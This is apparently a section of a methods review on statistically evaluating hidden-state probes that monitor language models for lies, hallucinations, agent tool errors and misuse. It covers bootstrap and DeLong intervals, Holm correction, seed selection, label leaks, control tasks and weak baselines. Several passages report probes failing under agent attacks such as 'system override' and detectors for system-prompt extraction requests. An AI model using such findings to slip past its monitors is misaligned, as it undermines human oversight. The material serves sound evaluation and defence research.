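*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings. A latent-class model that treated the repeated ratings as independent underestimated the error rates and produced intervals that were too narrow. Probes trained on the same labels and activations would probably share errors too.

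One response is to model the dependence. The method in the 2025 study adds a single parameter for the correlation between repeated ratings, which brought its intervals close to their intended coverage on a balanced set of items. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model that can represent how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree beyond what the true label explains.

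These methods still have to assume some structure for the shared errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops this assumption because language models share training data, synthetic data and methods, so their errors could depend on each other in any way. Without the assumption, the agreement pattern only narrows the error rates and the base rate to a range of possible values.

With trusted labels on a random sample, PPI avoids the problem because it doesn't require labellers to err independently. The 2025 study recommends PPI over its own latent-class model for estimating a population rate when such a sample exists. It reserves the latent-class model for quantities that PPI doesn't estimate, such as the probability that an individual item is a lie.

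## When does a higher score show that one probe is better?

Suppose two probes classify the same 400 replies. Probe G gets 340 right (85%) and probe H gets 328 right (82%). G may be the better probe, but it could also lead because the sample of replies happened to favor it, because a researcher tried many versions of G and kept the best, or because it picks up a cue in the test data that is unrelated to lying. Systematic label errors can also change a ranking, so the examples below assume the labels are correct.

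### Luck in the test items

Computed separately, the 95% margins are ±3.5 points for G's accuracy and ±3.8 points for H's, so the two intervals overlap. This overlap doesn't show that the lead is luck, because both probes judged the same replies and an unusually hard set would lower both scores. The uncertainty in the difference depends on how often the probes disagree.

A paired bootstrap accounts for this by scoring both probes on the same redrawn replies each time and recording the difference between their scores. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. The table gives the approximate result for two ways in which G could lead by 12 replies.

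| Only G is right | Only H is right | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 replies | 4 replies | 3 points | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| 56 replies | 44 replies | 3 points | −1.9 to 7.9 |

In the first case G is probably better, and in the second the same lead could easily be luck. Readers can't tell the two cases apart if a paper gives only the accuracies and their separate margins.

The bootstrap works for any metric. For AUROC there is also a formula, which Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988. Each lie gets a value, the share of honest replies it outscores, and each honest reply gets the share of lies that outscore it. The average over either group is the AUROC. To compare two probes, the researcher computes these values for both and takes the difference d for each reply. Then

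variance of the AUROC difference = (variance of d among lies / number of lies) + (variance of d among honest replies / number of honest replies)

Suppose a test set has 40 lies and 960 honest replies, and d has a standard deviation of 0.2 among the lies and 0.1 among the honest replies. The 95% margin is then ±0.062. Doubling the number of honest replies barely changes it, while doubling the number of lies reduces it to ±0.044. When lies are rare, a test set with thousands of replies may still be too small to tell two good probes apart.

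### Related rows and many comparisons

DeLong's formula and a bootstrap that resamples single rows, rather than whole tasks or facts, both assume that the rows are independent. Suppose 1,000 rows come from 100 tasks, 10 from each, and the difference between two probes has a correlation of 0.5 between rows of the same task. The rows carry as much information as about 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 182 independent ones, so the margin of error should be 2.3 times as wide as the one a row-by-row calculation gives.

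Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, kept each task's rows together when they compared probes. Their probes read an agent's activations just before it calls a tool and predict whether it will make an error. They trained the probes on ordinary AgentDojo tasks and tested them on other tasks, both without an attack and under three kinds of attack. The rivals were three simpler measures of the model's uncertainty:

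- the entropy of the tokens in the tool call, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens
- the average log-probability of those tokens
- the disagreement among four sampled outputs

With three models, four conditions and two metrics (AUROC and average precision), this makes 72 comparisons. If the probes in each comparison were equally good, 72 tests at the 5% level would produce 3.6 false positives on average.

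Holm's correction guards against this. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods are equally good. The correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Bhandari and Lingthep applied it separately to each metric's 36 comparisons, so the smallest p-value for each metric had to be below 0.0014 to count as significant.

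To get the p-values, they picked tasks at random, swapped the scores of the probe and the competing measure on every row of those tasks, and recomputed the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times per comparison. After correction for the 36 comparisons, six differences remained significant. All six favoured the simpler measures and came from Qwen2.5-14B under an attack called system override, where the probe's AUROC was 0.431, worse than guessing, and entropy's was 0.758. Each had a corrected p-value of 0.0036, the lowest that 10,000 swaps can give after that correction.

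The other 66 comparisons aren't necessarily ties. On Qwen2.5-7B, entropy's AUROC was 0.16 to 0.21 higher than the probe's in all four conditions, but none of these differences was significant after the correction. Bhandari and Lingthep also ran a second analysis, in which they resampled the tasks and made the 72 intervals wide enough that all of them would contain their true differences at once 95% of the time, and 22 of these intervals excluded zero.

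The paper attributes the gap between 6 and 22 significant results to differences in how the two procedures estimate uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the scores being swapped may be on different scales. Swapping makes sense only if they share a scale, because AUROC compares rows from different tasks, and the paper doesn't mention converting the scores to ranks first. When the count of significant results depends this much on the procedure, the sizes of the differences and their intervals are more informative than the count.

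### Picking the best of many versions

A researcher who tries many versions of a probe and reports the one with the highest test score is also selecting for luck. Suppose a model has 28 layers, a probe on any layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.86 on average. Trying four pooling rules and ten random seeds (starting values for the probe's weights) at each layer gives 1,120 versions, and the highest score among those would be about 0.90. In practice, the versions share much of their error because they are tested on the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller, but an ordinary confidence interval around the highest score doesn't correct for it.

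The usual remedy is to choose the version on validation data and test it once. Kramár and colleagues trained each design of the Gemini misuse probes with 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data and reported its test error. The table compares that seed with the one that ranked in the middle on validation data and the one that did best on the test data.

| Test error | Middle seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
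|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe with sliding window | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe, maximum of moving average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

Choosing seeds on the test data would have made the plain attention probe the best in the table, with an error of 1.8%. It would also have appeared to beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an error of 2.04%. Choosing seeds on validation data helped far less, and it made the last probe's result slightly worse.

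To compare designs, the researchers repeatedly resampled each design's 100 seeds and redid the selection. The sliding-window probe and a design found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search in which language models write and revise code, each beat both linear probes in every sample. A third design, trained as a sliding-window probe but using max pooling at inference, beat the linear probes in more than 99.9% of samples.

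None of the top three designs was clearly better than the others. The sliding-window probe beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51% of samples and the third design in 48%.

These percentages account for random variation in training but not in the choice of test prompts. The sliding-window probe's error was 2.64% and the AlphaEvolve design's was 2.53%. Two extra false alarms among the 812 long ordinary prompts would produce that gap. The intervals that Kramár and colleagues give for language-model classifiers account for the choice of test prompts but not for retraining. A narrower interval for Flash than for a probe therefore doesn't show that Flash's error is known more precisely, because the two intervals cover different sources of variation.

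Validation data can also favour the wrong version if they differ from the test data. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies containing an altered year and asked it to split them into single claims and correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Yen tested whether a probe trained on a different dataset, NQ-Swap, could tell the two kinds of claim apart. In NQ-Swap, a passage contains either the expected answer to a question or another name or date in its place.

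The probe's AUROC on the claims was 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer, and 0.53 at layer 22. Accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap data was a poor guide to which layer would do best on the claims. It was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82), but layer 20's AUROC on the claims was 0.63. A researcher who used the claims themselves to choose the layer could report 0.98, while a developer with no labelled claims might well have chosen layer 20 and got 0.63.

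### Cues and copies that leak the label

A probe can still get a large, stable lead by relying on the wrong cue. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) checked 14 benchmarks with a logistic regression that uses only six surface features of an answer, including its word count, its number of negations and how often it hedges. The classifier is not given the question or any activations.

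On HaluEval QA, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.973. Hallucinated answers there average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so a probe can score very well by detecting length. Another benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the features reached 0.971 on those. They reached 0.821 on MedHallu, which contains medical answers, 0.715 on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, and only 0.509 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

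Negations were the main cue in TruthfulQA. Its questions are about common misconceptions, so the right answer often denies something. A probe that responds to negation is therefore not just picking up an accident of wording, but it would still fail on true statements without negations. Namjoo and colleagues removed the question pairs that most reinforced the surface pattern until the surface classifier's AUROC fell to 0.528, which left 476 of 790 pairs. This deals with the six features they measured, but a probe may use others. A researcher who keeps the full dataset can at least report the surface classifier's score beside the probe's.

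Related rows on both sides of a train-test split cause another kind of leak. NQ-Swap stores each question twice, once with the original passage and once with an altered one. If a researcher splits the rows at random, one version often lands in the training set and the other in the test set. The two are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that has fitted the training version tends to get the test version wrong. In Yen's data, this pushed accuracy at layer 8 down to 0.244, far below chance. When Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

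An accuracy of 0.244 makes the leak obvious. More often, near-copies share a label, so the leak raises the score and is harder to notice.

Having the same problems in the training and validation sets can also distort a finer result while barely changing the main score. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a maths solution by Qwen3 would end in the right answer. They usually had four solutions to each problem, so with a random split, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with the training set. On the 4-billion-parameter model, AUROC was 0.817 with that split and 0.814 when they kept all solutions to a problem in the same set.

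But they also examined which wrong solutions the probe classified as right. It made this error more often when one step had made the solution unrecoverable than when the solution could still have been rescued at the end. With controls for length, difficulty and other factors, this gap was 8.5 percentage points with the random split and 3.7 with the split by problem. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a gap above 8 points as an effect, so the leak would have changed their conclusion.

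Training and test data can also share the wording of an attack. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting requests that try to extract a hidden system prompt. The detectors used token probabilities instead of activations, but the same problem can affect probes. One detector used the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input. The other appended a sentence in which the model says it will reveal its prompt, and used the probabilities of that sentence's tokens. On Llama-4-Scout, the first detector was slightly better when the attack templates and system prompts had appeared in training, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.976. When both were new, the first detector's AUROC fell to 0.545, while the second's was 0.950.

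### Control tasks, description length and shuffled labels

Even without a leak, a flexible probe may learn a task from its training labels instead of reading something the model already represents. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. In their control for part-of-speech tagging, every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

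Suppose a linear probe gets 95% on the real task and 65% on the control, while a larger probe gets 96% and 91%. The larger probe is one point more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 5 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations contain the property in an accessible form. To build a control for a truth probe, a researcher could give each fact a random label and use that label for every phrasing of the fact in both the training and test sets.

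Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed another measure in 2020, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then let the sender encode the next batch in fewer bits, and both sides retrain after each batch. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, which is 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

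If 1,000 balanced labels are split into batches of 100, 100, 200 and 600, a probe that averages 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits per label on successive batches has a total code length of 360 bits. A probe that needs more examples might average 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 475. Both perform equally well on the last batch, but the first learns more of the property from few labels.

Selectivity and description length matter most for claims about what a model represents. A developer who only wants an alarm has less reason to care whether the model or the probe computes the answer, as long as the alarm works on new data.

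A simpler control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, to see how high the score gets by luck. If the best layer reaches an AUROC of 0.62 with shuffled labels, then 0.62 with the real labels is no evidence that the probe has found a real signal. This control guards against overfitting and selection, but not against a misleading cue such as length, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as their link to truth. On HaluEval QA, the AUROC of a probe that measures only length would fall from about 0.97 to about 0.5, and a probe that measures truth would also fall to about 0.5.

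A single shuffled run can also mislead, because scores may vary widely between runs. Yen scored the 170 claims about altered years along random directions in the activation space. At layer 28, the middle 95% of the AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Yen suggests that a few directions with high variance separate such small, structured groups, but didn't test this.

At layer 19, the NQ-Swap probe had an AUROC of 0.91, with a bootstrap interval of 0.86 to 0.95, but 2.5% of random directions reached 0.92. The interval only shows how the probe would do on other claims of the same kind, so it can't rule out that a random direction would score as well as the one trained on NQ-Swap.

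After Holm's correction for 21 layers, only layer 28 beat the random directions, with a corrected p-value of 0.02. When Yen drew random directions that followed the spread of the claims' activations, that p-value rose to 0.15. A comparison with 100 shuffled-label probes could not give a significant result, however good the real probe was, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which becomes 0.21 after correction.

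### Rivals that are too weak

A probe can also look good because nobody tried something simple. Subhnil and colleagues wanted to find the step at which a wrong maths solution became unrecoverable. To label it, they had the model continue each solution from many points, 4 to 16 times per point, and marked the first step from which the success rate never again exceeded 10%. These steps tend to come late, so the researchers added a baseline that knows only the number of steps L:

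predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number

The rule's one parameter, f, was fitted on other problems. With f = 0.7, the rule picks step 14 of every 21-step solution. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the label.

| Method, Qwen3-4B | Hits on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Length rule | 48% |
| Probes trained on the success rates of continuations | 34–36% |
| Probes trained on whether the final answer was right | 30–34% |

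Each kind of probe had two sets of inputs and five seeds, and all 20 runs scored below the rule. Without the rule for comparison, a score of 36% could look like success, because a random guess in a 21-step solution is a hit less than a quarter of the time.

A probe trained directly on the labelled steps came closer to the rule, scoring 45–46% against 47% on a larger test set, but Subhnil and colleagues report that it beat the rule in none of ten runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) with one weighting of the training loss and by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) with another. The activations may therefore contain a little more information than length does. The labels are noisy, and for about half of the solutions the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier step, so better data could change the result.

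In the same study, whether a probe passed depended on the strength of the baseline. To pass, the probe had to predict whether the final answer was right with an AUROC at least 0.05 higher than that of the best text-based baseline, a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. That baseline was a set of decision trees using 11 features of the solution's text, such as how often it backtracks. The probe reached 0.81 on both models, and the trees reached 0.78 and 0.77. The intervals for the probe's lead excluded zero, but the lead was below the margin. The probe would have passed if the researchers had tried only logistic regression on the same 11 features, which reached 0.755 and 0.738.

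A poorly trained baseline has the same effect. On a set of other classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues found that their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944. They attribute the shortfall to training settings meant for much larger probes. Their attention probe reached 0.975, which is 0.16 higher than their linear probe but only 0.03 higher than the earlier logistic regression. The same settings may have lowered the linear probes' scores in the Gemini comparison, although better training probably wouldn't fix a mean-pooled probe that misses nearly every attack in a long prompt.

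### The same text at the same moment

A text-only baseline should get the same text as the probe, up to the same token. If the probe is applied at the end of an answer and the text classifier gets only the question, the probe may score higher because it has access to the answer.

The imbalance can also favour the rival. Bhandari and Lingthep's probes read activations before the tool call, but two of the three rivals used the probabilities of the call's tokens, and the third compared four complete outputs. A developer who can wait until the agent has written the call may well prefer entropy for these models. But the comparison doesn't show that, before the call, the activations contained less information than the text. It also left out 311 steps where the agent failed to make a required call, because the two token measures had no tokens to score. The probe could score those steps.

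The comparison is unfair if one side has far more labels or computation, even when both have the same text. A model calculates its activations from the text, so an ideal classifier given the text and the model could match any probe. In practice, a probe's advantage is that it may need fewer labels or less computation to extract the same information. That advantage can be small. On Yen's claims, a separate language model trained to recognise contradictions was given the biography and the claim, and distinguished restored years from copied ones with an AUROC of 0.998, while the probe reached 0.98 at its best layer.
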